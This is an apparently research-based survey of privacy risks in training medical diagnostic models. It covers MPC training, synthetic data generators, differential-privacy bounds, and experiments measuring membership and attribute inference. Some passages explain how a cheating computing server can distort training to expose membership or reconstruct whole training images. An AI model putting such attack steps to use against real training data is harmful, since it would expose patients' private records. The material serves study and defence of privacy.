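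To limit overhead, most systems assume semi-honest parties. The usual justification is that cheating would show up in the model's accuracy, and a company caught cheating would lose its reputation. Jagielski and colleagues show that the risk of getting caught can be close to zero.

The attacker is one of the computing servers. In nearly all semi-honest protocols, such a server can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication without seeing the values involved. To find out whether a record was in the training data, the attacker distorts the predicted probability for that record during training, so the model learns it as if it were mislabelled. Models leak more about mislabelled records than about ordinary ones, so the record becomes easier to detect in the finished model.

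The table shows the share of training records that the attacker identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Dataset | Model | Honest training | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Logistic regression | 3.0 | 76.0 |
| Texas | Neural network | 0.8 | 46.6 |
| Purchase | Logistic regression | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Purchase | Neural network | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | Logistic regression | 0.18 | 4.8 |
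| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | Neural network | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The effect varies widely, and the jump on Texas is by far the largest. The attack can also be noticeable. The models of clothing lost at most 2 per cent of their accuracy, which the other parties could easily miss, but the neural network trained on Purchase lost 8 per cent on average.

The same servers can also recover whole training images. In the last batch, the attacker multiplies one record's gradient by 10,000 so that it outweighs everything the model has learned. Because the gradient is a multiple of the record, the weights become a scaled copy of that record. In the three-feature example, patient A would shift the weights by a very large multiple of (6, 14, 1). On images of clothing, the average pixel in the reconstruction was off by 1.7 per cent of the brightness range for logistic regression and 3.6 per cent for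 a neural network. The attack is easy to notice, but only after the attacker has the image, when the model's accuracy falls to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Jagielski and colleagues ran these experiments on small models in a plaintext simulator, an ordinary program that imitates the protocol's approximations and inserts the errors a cheating server could add. They did not attack a running MPC system. However, the weakness they exploit is well established, and SEEK used the same kind of shift to steal weights during inference.

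A protocol with malicious security prevents these attacks. Jagielski and colleagues say this significantly increases running time, but they give no figure. With the authentication tags described earlier, the servers must compute on a tag alongside every value, which suggests at least twice the arithmetic, not counting the checks themselves.

Jagielski and colleagues also propose protecting only the softmax or sigmoid step against cheating, a partial remedy that needs less computation. Softmax takes less than 1 per cent of computing time in one existing system. Protecting this step would stop the membership attack in its present form, and since a correct probability never exceeds 1, it should also rule out the 10,000-fold gradient. They warn that attackers may adapt.

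### The finished model

Secure aggregation and MPC are meant to produce the same model as ordinary training, apart from rounding. In federated learning, the partner hospitals receive the model's weights in every round, so they have white-box access and can run the image reconstruction attacks without seeing an update. MPC training can avoid giving them this access, because the servers can keep the finished weights secret-shared and use the shares directly for secure inference.

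Once the hospitals release the model or let clients query it, though, attackers can invert it like any other, because the masks used in secure aggregation cancel out and don't protect the finished model. The noise that participants add remains in the model, so if they calibrate it for differential privacy, the same bound covers the model and every answer it gives.

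## Producing synthetic training data, with and without a privacy guarantee

Secure aggregation and MPC training do not remove traces of patients from the finished model. Training the diagnostic model only on synthetic records is meant to weaken those traces. The amount of information about a real patient that reaches the deployed model then depends mainly on the generator that produces the records.

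### From the patient's record to the deployed model

Information about a patient must pass through three steps to reach the insurer. The generator's parameters may store parts of real records or whole ones. The synthetic records contain some of what the generator stores, and the diagnostic model retains some of what the synthetic records contain. If no later step uses the real records, each step can lose information about a patient but cannot add any.

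*SoK*, a survey of synthetic images by Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by whether the owner releases the generator, the synthetic dataset or the diagnostic model. Someone who holds the generator can draw unlimited samples and compute gradients. The recipient of a synthetic dataset has a fixed number of records, and a client of the diagnostic model sees only its answers. A hospital that needs only the diagnostic model should therefore not release the generator or the synthetic dataset. *How to DP-fy Your Data* by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), a survey written mostly by Google researchers, adds that the owner can delete the generator after producing the synthetic data, which rules out any later attack on the generator.

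### Generators without a guarantee

Statistical offices often synthesise tables with sequential decision trees, known as CART. For a table of age, disease and genetic marker, the program first draws an age from the real ages. It then fits a decision tree that predicts disease from age, follows the tree to the group of real patients who match the drawn age, and copies the disease of a random patient in that group. A second tree uses age and disease to supply the marker in the same way. Slokom and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which CART gave reliable predictions with a low risk of disclosure. CART also works well on tables that mix numbers and categories.

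A generative adversarial network, described earlier for faces, can also produce tables. CTGAN, a widely used version, adapts the generator to tables that contain both numbers and categories, including very rare categories.

Diffusion models now produce the most realistic images. During training, the program adds noise to real images and a network learns to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. A hospital would usually fine-tune a public model, such as Stable Diffusion, on its own X-rays instead of training one from scratch. Often it would train only a small set of added parameters.

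### Rare patients and the limits of looking different

Suppose the hospital has treated only one patient with a rare lung disease, and that patient carries the marker. A finely split tree puts this patient in a group of one. Every synthetic person with that disease then gets the value "carrier", because there is no other value to copy. An insurer who knows that the patient was the hospital's only case can then infer that the patient carries the marker. Requiring at least five patients per group makes this less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what the data reveal.

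Neural generators have a similar weakness. Training lowers the average error over all records. The network can learn a general rule for the thousands of patients who resemble each other, but it can often lower its error on an unusual patient only by storing that patient's details. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one record can change the parameters. In *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), the diffusion model was the only synthesiser tested that memorised individuals, and it mostly put atypical people at risk.

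Synthetic records can reveal private information even when they look different from the originals. The synthetic people with the rare disease may be 50 and 61 years old, so no row matches the real patient, yet every one of those rows reveals the marker. In an extreme case, a generator could output each real X-ray as a mirrored negative. None of its images would resemble an original pixel by pixel, but anyone could reverse the changes and recover the originals.

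Filters that remove close likenesses address only part of this problem. In *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, Festag (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,000 eye photographs from 704 people, then discarded synthetic images that a second network could trace to one of them. The filter detected more than 97 per cent of such threats, but it also discarded the more realistic images. The discarded images scored 51.3 and the remaining ones 82.6 on a standard measure of distance from the real photographs, where lower is closer. The filter checks one image at a time, so it cannot limit what thousands of accepted images reveal together.

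### Noisy marginals

For tables, the best-established way to get a privacy guarantee is to reduce the real records to a few marginals, add noise to them, and build the synthetic table from the noisy counts alone. A marginal is a table of counts for a small group of columns. The marginal for disease and marker might show 180 carriers with pneumonia and 1 carrier with the rare disease. Adding or removing a patient changes one of these counts by 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, the two counts might become 184 and −3. The common pattern is still visible, but nobody can reliably tell whether the rare patient was in the data. Under the standard formula given by Ponomareva and colleagues, this much noise gives an ε just under 1, with δ at 1 in 100,000.

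The hospital cannot measure every marginal, because each one uses part of the privacy budget, the total ε the hospital allows. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to measure. PrivBayes arranges the columns in a network in which each depends on a few others, measures those groups with noise, and then generates each synthetic record column by column. According to *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), Israel used PrivBayes to release its national registry of live births. MST chooses all its marginals at once, while AIM chooses them in rounds, each time looking for one that its current model of the data reproduces badly. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) attributes much of AIM's success to choosing in rounds.

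All three methods have difficulty with patterns that involve many columns together. A full table of counts for 20 yes-or-no columns has more than a million cells, and most would hold only noise.

### Training the generator with DP-SGD

Neural generators usually get their privacy guarantee from DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. In a generative adversarial network, only the discriminator, which compares real and artificial records, needs DP-SGD, provided no other part of the network uses the real records. Slokom and colleagues tested a version of CTGAN that works this way. If the hospital used a diffusion model, it would apply DP-SGD while fine-tuning the model on its X-rays.

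The same approach works for clinical notes. The hospital fine-tunes a public language model on the notes with DP-SGD, prompts it to write new ones, for instance by naming a disease, and trains its own model on the synthetic notes. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method for text when there is enough data and computing power. It typically needs data from at least tens of thousands of people, and it takes a lot of computing power because the trainer has to compute a separate gradient for every note and use very large batches.

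### Private Evolution

Private Evolution works in rounds and needs only a public model that can produce random examples and variations of a given example. It does not train on the real records.

1. The public model produces a set of random candidates, for instance artificial X-rays.
2. Each real record votes for the candidate most similar to it. The hospital counts the votes on its own computer.
3. The hospital adds Gaussian noise to every candidate's count.
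4. It keeps the candidates with high noisy counts, asks the public model for variations of them, and returns to step 2.

A patient with one record casts one vote per round, so adding or removing that patient changes one count by 1. The noisy counts are the only information taken from the real data. The public model's provider receives only artificial examples, so the hospital can use a commercial service. The total ε depends on the amount of noise and the number of rounds.

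*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) adapts Private Evolution to tables and replaces the public model with simple random changes. Its program, Tab-PE, nudges numbers up or down and redraws some categories at random, making smaller changes as the rounds go on. In the early rounds it samples candidates in proportion to their votes, so a popular candidate can appear several times. Later it keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. It needs 15 to 20 rounds. Earlier researchers had used a language model to generate the variations when they tried Private Evolution on tables, and were not satisfied with the results.

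The privacy guarantee holds even when the candidates are poor, but the quality of the synthetic data has weaker theoretical support. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) notes that the first analysis of its accuracy made strong assumptions about the data, which later work has relaxed. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) observes more generally that most methods that are competitive in practice have no accuracy guarantee.

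| Method | Usual data | What it takes from the real records | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential trees (CART) | Tables | Real values, copied from groups of similar people | None in the usual form |
| Generative adversarial network | Tables, images | The discriminator's gradients | DP-SGD on the discriminator |
| Noisy marginals (PrivBayes, MST, AIM) | Tables | Counts for small groups of columns | Noise on the counts |
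| Fine-tuned diffusion model | Images | Gradients | DP-SGD, if the trainer uses it |
| Fine-tuned language model | Text | Gradients | DP-SGD, if the trainer uses it |
| Private Evolution | Images, text, tables | Votes for artificial candidates | Noise on the vote counts |

### How good the data are

Noisy marginals still perform best on ordinary tables. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks in which marginal-based methods consistently beat generative adversarial networks trained with differential privacy. A stricter guarantee also makes their output only slightly less useful. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025), classifiers trained on AIM's output scored 0.71 on a table of bank customers at both ε = 1 and ε = 5, and 0.67 at ε = 0.2. On the other four tables, increasing ε from 1 to 5 raised scores by at most 0.03.

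Tran and colleagues argue that such benchmarks overstate how well marginal methods work, because the usual tables contain few patterns that involve many columns. They found that shallow decision trees predict almost as well as deep ones on these tables, so they also tested tables on which deep trees do much better. The table below shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on different data and tested on real records. PrivGSD evolves a synthetic table until its marginals match noisy ones.

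| Training data | Artificial Characters | Person Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real records, no guarantee | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| Tab-PE, ε = 1 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| PrivGSD, ε = 1 | 40.4 | 56.5 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 23.2 | 59.5 |

Tab-PE also ran 28 times faster than AIM in a speed test and was only about one percentage point less accurate on the usual benchmark tables. But on the two harder tables, its accuracy was still 14 to 31 points below that of the real records. A hospital whose diagnoses depend on combinations of many measurements could lose a lot of accuracy with either method, even if the method scored well on a standard benchmark.

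Chung and colleagues compared image generators on photographs of celebrities and skin conditions and on chest X-rays. Diffusion models generally balanced usefulness and privacy better than the adversarial networks and older autoencoders the team tested. Classifiers trained on the best synthetic images could also achieve a better balance than classifiers trained on real images with DP-SGD. However, Chung and colleagues measured privacy with membership attacks, so a generator can do well in this comparison without a guaranteed bound on privacy loss. Ponomareva and colleagues describe synthesis with a privacy guarantee as still at an early stage for both images and text.

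The evidence on text is mixed. Tran and colleagues report that an earlier version of Private Evolution clearly outperformed language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, whereas Ponomareva and colleagues prefer fine-tuning. The two views are compatible if Private Evolution does better when data or computing power is limited, but a hospital would have to compare the two methods on its own notes.

### Why the guarantee reaches the deployed model

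A guarantee on the generator also covers everything that anyone computes from its output. Let $K$ be the private procedure that produces the synthetic data, and let $g$ be any later computation. The result of $g$ falls in a set $S$ exactly when the synthetic data fall in the set $g^{-1}(S)$ of datasets that lead there. The definition of differential privacy already covers that set, so

$$\Pr[g(K(D_1))\in S] = \Pr[K(D_1)\in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in g^{-1}(S)] = e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[g(K(D_2))\in S].$$

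This is the post-processing property. Here $g$ can include training the diagnostic model, answering the insurer's queries and running the best possible inversion attack on the answers. If the procedure satisfies a weaker definition with a δ, the same argument shows that the output of $g$ satisfies it with the same δ.

The hospital can therefore use ordinary methods to train as many models as it likes on the synthetic data. If the generator was trained with DP-SGD, the hospital can also draw any number of records from it. Staff can read and label the synthetic records, which they could not do freely with the originals.

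The property holds only if $g$ makes no further use of the real records. If the hospital later fine-tunes the diagnostic model on real X-rays, that step needs its own guarantee, and the ε values add up. An ε of 1 for the generator and 2 for the fine-tuning gives a total of 3. If the fine-tuning has no guarantee, the final model has none either.

A hospital that needs only one model can instead train it on the real records with DP-SGD. Ponomareva and colleagues say this is generally easier than producing a good synthetic dataset, which has to serve many purposes, some of them unforeseen.

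### From epsilon to a bound on inversion

The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn about one attribute. Suppose the insurer guesses that a patient's attribute has the value $v$, and let $o$ be what the insurer observes, whether a synthetic dataset or a model trained on it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[v \mid o]}{\Pr[\text{not } v \mid o]} = \frac{\Pr[o \mid v]}{\Pr[o \mid \text{not } v]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[v]}{\Pr[\text{not } v]} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr[v]}{\Pr[\text{not } v]}.$$

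The posterior odds are at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the prior odds. If the attribute has ten equally likely values, the prior is 0.1 and the prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. At ε = 1, the posterior odds are at most 2.718 × 0.111 = 0.302, or a probability of 0.302 / 1.302 = 0.23. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, so the odds can reach 331 and the probability 0.997.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest probability from a prior of 0.1 | Highest probability from a prior of 1 in a million |
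|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 1 in 370,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.86 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.997 | 1 in 340 |

Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 10 reasonable in practice and values below 1 a strong guarantee. But for an attribute with few possible values, an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing. Some procedures reveal as much as the bound allows. If the hospital flipped each patient's marker with a probability of 0.1 before publishing it, the procedure would satisfy ε = 2.2. An insurer who had thought either value equally likely would then be 90 per cent sure of the patient's marker, the most that this ε allows.

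The prior in this calculation has to be the probability that the insurer would assign after seeing every other patient's record. In the earlier example, the model raised the probability that a patient carried the marker from 0.30 to 0.66, which multiplies the odds by 4.5. A model with ε = 1 can allow this, even though 4.5 exceeds 2.7, because it is a population inference that rests on thousands of other patients' records.

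The limit on the probability also depends on how the developer defines neighbouring datasets. The calculation above compares two datasets in which the same patient has different values, so it needs a guarantee for replacing a record. Many developers state ε for adding or removing a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the ε in the calculation doubles. A stated ε of 1 then limits the probability to 0.45 instead of 0.23.

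### Tighter bounds

The odds bound assumes that the noise happens to fall in the most revealing way the definition permits. An attacker's average chance of success is often much lower. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct it. If the best guess without the model succeeds with probability κ, then under ε-differential privacy the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

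$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With κ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this bound is 0.27. That is looser than the odds bound of 0.23, but it also holds when ε refers to adding or removing a record, in which case the odds bound rises to 0.45.

Under this formula, a large ε can fail to protect a single attribute and still prevent the reconstruction of an entire image. An attacker who knows little about an X-ray has a minute chance of guessing it, and that chance is still minute when multiplied by 2,981. Balle and colleagues proved that in such cases ε can be large, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of values in the record. But whoever sets the threshold decides what counts as a successful reconstruction. If the corner of the X-ray shows the patient's date of birth, an attacker who recovers only the date has done harm, and the date has a far higher prior probability than the whole image.

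Balle and colleagues also derived a sharper bound for Gaussian noise, which Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, then improved. The newer bound uses the whole trade-off between an attacker's two kinds of error instead of a single ε. For a membership attacker with a false-positive rate of α, let $f(\alpha)$ be the lowest possible share of members that the attacker misses. Then

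$$\text{chance of success} \le 1 - f(\kappa).$$

The chance of guessing an attribute with a prior of 0.1 is no higher than the best true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1. The same formula applies to attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out one person in the data.

Suppose the hospital releases one count with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the largest change that replacing one record can cause. With δ at 1 in 100,000, this corresponds to an ε of about 4.4. From a prior of 0.1, the odds bound, ignoring δ, allows a probability of 0.90. The sharper bound of Balle and colleagues is

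$$e^{-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2},$$

where ρ is half the squared ratio of the largest change to the noise, here 0.5. It gives 0.52. The bound of Kulynych and colleagues gives 0.39 for exactly the same release. Nothing about the data or the noise has changed, only the precision of the calculation.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) showed in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction under DP-SGD. They gave the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, and every noisy gradient from training. They then fixed ε at 4 and varied how often training used each record. When each step used about 1 per cent of the records, the attacker's chance of identifying the training image was at most about 0.20, and their best attack reached 0.15. When each step used nearly all the records, the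 bound was 0.35 and the best attack reached 0.32. The attacks came close to the bounds, so there is little room for tighter bounds in this setting. Someone who receives only synthetic records, or a model trained on them, sees far less than this attacker did.

Calculating privacy risk more precisely can also improve the data. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of sentences, and capped an attack's advantage over guessing at 15 percentage points. Their bound let them add about 20 per cent less noise than an older one, which raised accuracy from 52 to 70 per cent. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, from the European synthetic health data project SYNTHIA, describes a case with Gaussian noise where the usual way of converting a privacy guarantee into a risk gives 99 per cent and the new one gives at most 26 per cent.

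A hospital can make its release look safer by assuming an unrealistically low prior. Kulynych and colleagues therefore want the choice of prior to be justified openly, and also give a bound on the attacker's gain that holds for every prior. For the noisy count above, the bound is 38 percentage points.

### How the guarantee is lost

All these bounds assume that ε accounts for every use of the real records, including uses during data preparation, which are easy to miss. Many programs need the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories. If the hospital takes the highest age from its own table, it reveals that it treated someone aged 104, and a list of diagnoses from the table can reveal that a patient had a rare disease. Tran and colleagues assume that the ranges and the share of records in each class are already known, but note that developers can estimate the ranges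 with differential privacy. Tab-PE performed about equally well without knowing the class shares. The hospital can avoid the problem by using an age range of 0 to 120 and a public list of disease codes.

Tuning can break the guarantee in the same way. If the hospital trains 50 generators and keeps the one whose data work best on real patients, its choice depends on those patients' data. A filter like Festag's also depends on real data, because it compares synthetic images with real ones. The hospital has to count the privacy loss from such steps in ε or carry them out on public data.

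Table synthesis usually assumes one row per person, but many patients have several. A patient with eight visits in a dataset protected at ε = 1 per row has a guarantee of only ε = 8, and the highest probability in the worked example rises from 0.23 to 0.997. The hospital can merge each patient's visits into one record, limit how many it uses, or apply the guarantee to all of a patient's records together. Even then, a hereditary disease may appear in several relatives' records. Imperfect identifiers cause the same problem, for example when one patient has two patient numbers. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, so a hospital that publishes a new synthetic dataset every year uses more of its privacy budget each time on patients who remain in the data.

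A public model may also have learned a patient's details before the hospital used it. Suppose a newspaper described the patient with the rare disease, and the article was in the training data of the language model that the hospital fine-tunes. The generator might reproduce the patient's details even if the hospital had removed the patient's record. The guarantee is still formally correct, because it compares the output with and without the hospital's record, and the details can appear in both cases. Private Evolution has the same weakness when it draws its candidates from a public model. Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to understand every component of their generator, which is difficult when the provider of a public model doesn't disclose its training data.

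## How much models trained on synthetic data leak in experiments

Without a mathematical guarantee, only experiments can show how much a model trained on synthetic data reveals about the real people behind that data. Some experiments run an inversion attack like the insurer's and count how often it infers the right attribute. Others test membership inference, which is easier to score but doesn't show what else an attacker could learn about a person. A correct guess about an attribute may come from patterns in the population rather than the person's own record, so experimenters also need to run the attack on people outside the data for comparison.

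### A model of who will move house

In 2023, Slokom and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the insurer's attack. They used 76,904 Dutch records to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict who would move house. They then trained the same kind of model on synthetic records made with CART, the column-by-column method described earlier. In two further versions, they altered gender, age and income in the synthetic records. They swapped values between records in one version and recoded each value at random with fixed probabilities in the other.

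The attacker tries to infer a person's gender, age group or income group. They know the person's less sensitive attributes and whether the person really moved, and they can send the model unlimited queries. The strongest of the three attacks is a version of the warfarin attack, so it also needs the attribute distributions and a table of the model's errors. The figures below show its precision, the share of its guesses that were correct. The first three columns of figures are for attackers who hold the same 2013 records used in training.

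| Model trained on | Gender | Age | Income | Income, same people's 2015 records | Income, people outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic records | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic records with swapping | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic records with random recoding | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
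| No model, guessing from the distributions | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Synthetic data alone halved the precision for income and left the attacker with almost no advantage for gender and none for age. Random recoding lowered the precision for income to 0.16, slightly worse than guessing. Neither step made the model noticeably worse at its task. Its F1 score, which here gives movers and stayers equal weight, was 0.595 with both real and synthetic records and 0.594 with recoded ones. But random guessing scored 0.49, so the original model was weak and had less accuracy to lose than a diagnostic model that doctors rely on.

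The forest trained on real data had evidently memorised individual records. On the 2015 records, in which some people's attributes had changed over the two years, the attack's score fell from 0.69 to 0.25 for income and from 0.68 to 0.02 for age. In the warfarin study, by contrast, the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training data. Synthetic training helped so much with the Dutch model because the real-data version had memorised so much. It would help much less against an attack that relies on patterns across a population, as in the warfarin study.

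The people outside the data are an imperfect comparison because they were new to the country and may differ from everyone else. The attack's precision on their income was also identical to four decimal places for all four models, which suggests that the models' answers did not influence the attack's guesses.

The attacker's prior knowledge mattered as much as the training data. Another attack on the real-data model used only predicted labels and the attribute distributions, and reached 0.21 for income, barely above guessing. An institute could therefore block the strongest attack, in the form tested, by not publishing the table of errors. This defence would be fragile because random forests usually fit their training records very closely, so an attacker could assume a near-perfect table instead.

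Slokom and colleagues also scored each person's risk separately. At best, about 92 per cent of people counted as protected, while an attacker could easily infer the age and income of the other 8 per cent. They conclude that the model retained some information about the original data. The evidence is thin, because the measure also counts lucky guesses as exposure. Guessing from the distributions alone gives the right age about 12 per cent of the time and the right income about 20 per cent of the time.

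Slokom and colleagues tried CTGAN both without differential privacy and with a guarantee of ε = 3. The resulting models found almost no movers, so there was little point in attacking them. The experiment therefore gives no inversion result for a generator with differential privacy.

### Canaries in image classifiers

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, looked at the most exposed records instead of the average. They planted 500 canaries in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each canary was a photograph with a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. General patterns don't explain such a label, so a network can fit it only by memorising the photograph. For most methods, they trained 32 models, with each canary in the training data of half of them, and then ran the LiRA membership attack on the models.

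They compared four ways of replacing the private photographs. Coreset selection keeps an informative subset of the real photographs, so the result is not synthetic in the usual sense. Dataset distillation adjusts a small set of artificial images until training on them affects a network much as training on the originals does. Data-free distillation trains a teacher model on the private photographs, then trains a student model on generated images and the teacher's outputs for them. The diffusion method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the private photographs and uses it to generate a new version of each one.

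| Method | What the final model trains on | Accuracy (%) | Canaries detected at 0.1% false positives (%) | Training time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All the real photographs | 94.78 | 100.00 | 1 |
| Coreset selection | 20,000 real photographs | 92.57 | 72.94 | 2.9 |
| Data-free distillation | Generated images with a teacher's answers | 92.09 | 43.38 | 2.9 |
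| Fine-tuned diffusion | New versions of the private photographs | 82.64 | 12.65 | 385.4 |
| Dataset distillation, started from public images | 10,000 artificial images | 80.42 | 0.18 | 39.7 |
| DP-SGD, shorter training | The real photographs | 83.26 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| DP-SGD, longer training | The real photographs | 90.36 | 9.31 | 1.9 |

An attacker who guessed at random would detect 0.1 per cent of the canaries. By that standard, three of the four synthetic methods leaked a lot of information about the most exposed photographs.

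The 12.65 per cent for diffusion depends on how the images are produced. In that test, each replacement image was generated from a private photograph and kept its label, even if the label was wrong. When Zhao and Zhang generated images from text descriptions alone, detection fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is some encouragement for a hospital that would generate X-rays from disease names, but the evidence is limited because generating from text discards the wrong labels that make these canaries detectable. An unusual patient's X-ray might still be detectable even with a correct label.

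### How a student model leaks photographs it never saw

In data-free distillation, private information leaks to the student model through the teacher model's outputs, even though the student never trains on a private photograph and the generated images may look nothing like one.

Suppose the teacher has memorised a cat photograph with the label "dog". The generator produces images that match statistics stored inside the teacher, and some of them happen to produce the same output from the teacher as the mislabelled cat. Zhao and Zhang show an image that scored only 0.17 for visual similarity to a canary, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the teacher's scores across the ten classes were almost the same for both, with a correlation of nearly 0.999. By learning to reproduce those scores, the student also learns part of what the teacher memorised.

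The student's predicted labels show little sign of this. It assigned the wrong label to only 5.28 per cent of the canaries, compared with 100 per cent for the teacher. However, LiRA can succeed even when the student predicts the right label. If models not exposed to the canary usually give "dog" a probability of 0.01, and this student gives it 0.10, the attacker has strong evidence even though the student still predicts "cat".

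A hospital should therefore not use a model trained on real X-rays to label synthetic ones unless that model has its own privacy guarantee. Otherwise the labels carry information about the real X-rays to the final model, bypassing the generator, and any guarantee on the generator no longer covers that final model.

### Near-copies that a membership test misses

Dataset distillation has to start from some set of images, and developers commonly use real ones. One distillation method matches the path that a network's parameters take during training. When it started from private photographs, the artificial images it produced were near-copies, and anyone who received them would recognise the originals. The model trained on these images had 81.81 per cent accuracy and a detection rate of only 1.51 per cent, which suggests good protection even though the images themselves exposed the photographs.

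Zhao and Zhang attribute the low rate to the final model memorising the distilled images, which are slightly distorted versions of the private ones. An original photograph resembles these images but does not match them, so the model responds to it much as it would to any photograph of that kind. LiRA allows for ordinary variations such as mirroring and cropping, but not for this unusual distortion.

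A membership test can therefore miss the kind of leak that model inversion exploits. Zhao and Zhang did not run an inversion attack on the final model, but their explanation gives reason for concern. If the model has memorised near-copies of real photographs, an attacker who reconstructed them would get something close to the originals.

The leak came almost entirely from the starting images. In a related method that matches average features, the attack detected 88.89 per cent of the canaries that had served as starting images and 0.16 per cent of the others. Starting from public images of the same classes removed nearly all of the measured leak and the visible resemblance. This lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in the method that matches training paths and by about 9 points in the method that matches average features.

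### The comparison with DP-SGD

Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the synthetic methods balances privacy, accuracy and computing time better than DP-SGD, which trains directly on the real photographs. The figures mostly support this. At similar accuracy, DP-SGD exposed 0.40 per cent of the canaries, compared with 12.65 per cent for diffusion, and took about a thousandth of the time.

Dataset distillation from public images comes closest to an exception, with a detection rate of 0.18 per cent. The 32 models give 8,000 cases in which a canary was in the training data, so the two rates correspond to about 14 and 32 detections, and chance alone would produce 8 in each case. DP-SGD was still about three percentage points more accurate and roughly a hundred times faster.

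Zhao and Zhang trained these models with DP-SGD but added very little noise, so ε is about 44 million for the shorter training and 180 million for the longer. At these values the privacy bound guarantees nothing useful. The comparison does show that clipping each gradient and adding a trace of noise worked well against this particular attack. A hospital that needs an ε small enough to give a meaningful guarantee would probably lose more accuracy, as in the SIGuard study, where DP-SGD roughly halved accuracy on the same collection of photographs.

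This may also help explain why Chung and colleagues judged synthetic images more favourably, since DP-SGD is a much weaker alternative when it adds enough noise to give a real privacy guarantee.

### Mixing real and generated images

Developers who have few real images often add generated ones instead of replacing the real ones. In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that this can make the real images easier to identify as training data. They combined 100 real images per class with 400 generated ones, trained an image classifier on the mixture and ran four membership attacks on it.

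Their explanation starts from the fact that generated images share small artefacts of the generator and so resemble one another. With λ generated images for each real one, the average of a class moves towards the generated images:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mu_{\text{real}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mu_{\text{syn}}.$$

Here μ stands for the average of the features that a network extracts from the images. Suppose that, on one feature, the real images average 0 and the generated ones 10. With λ = 4, the average of the mixture is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. The real images are now the outliers of their own class, and the network has to memorise them more individually. Li and colleagues measure memorisation of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

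$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

If a network correctly classifies 98 per cent of the X-rays in its training data and 60 per cent of other X-rays, the score is 0.38.

Extra images of any kind also reduce overfitting, which works against the predicted effect by making every training image harder to detect. Li and colleagues therefore compared the mixed model with two others. One was trained only on the same 100 real images per class, and the other was given additional real images until it was as accurate as the mixed model. The table gives detection rates for some of the tests at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

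| Generator | Real images | Attack | Same real images only (%) | More real images, equal accuracy (%) | Real and generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100 classes of everyday photographs | RMIA, a likelihood-ratio test | 12.0 | 7.9 | 21.2 |
| Flux-mini | 10 classes of everyday photographs | RMIA | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Google's Nano Banana | Faces of 3 people | Trained transformer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
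| Google's Nano Banana | Faces of 3 people | RMIA | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Faces of 3 people | Trained random forest | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Another test used faces of ten people and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on those faces. The detection rate was 9.5 per cent for the mixed model and 0.1 per cent for the equally accurate model trained only on real images. Li and colleagues report that mixing increased leakage in every comparison between equally accurate models, though some attacks detected nothing in either model at the strictest false-positive rate.

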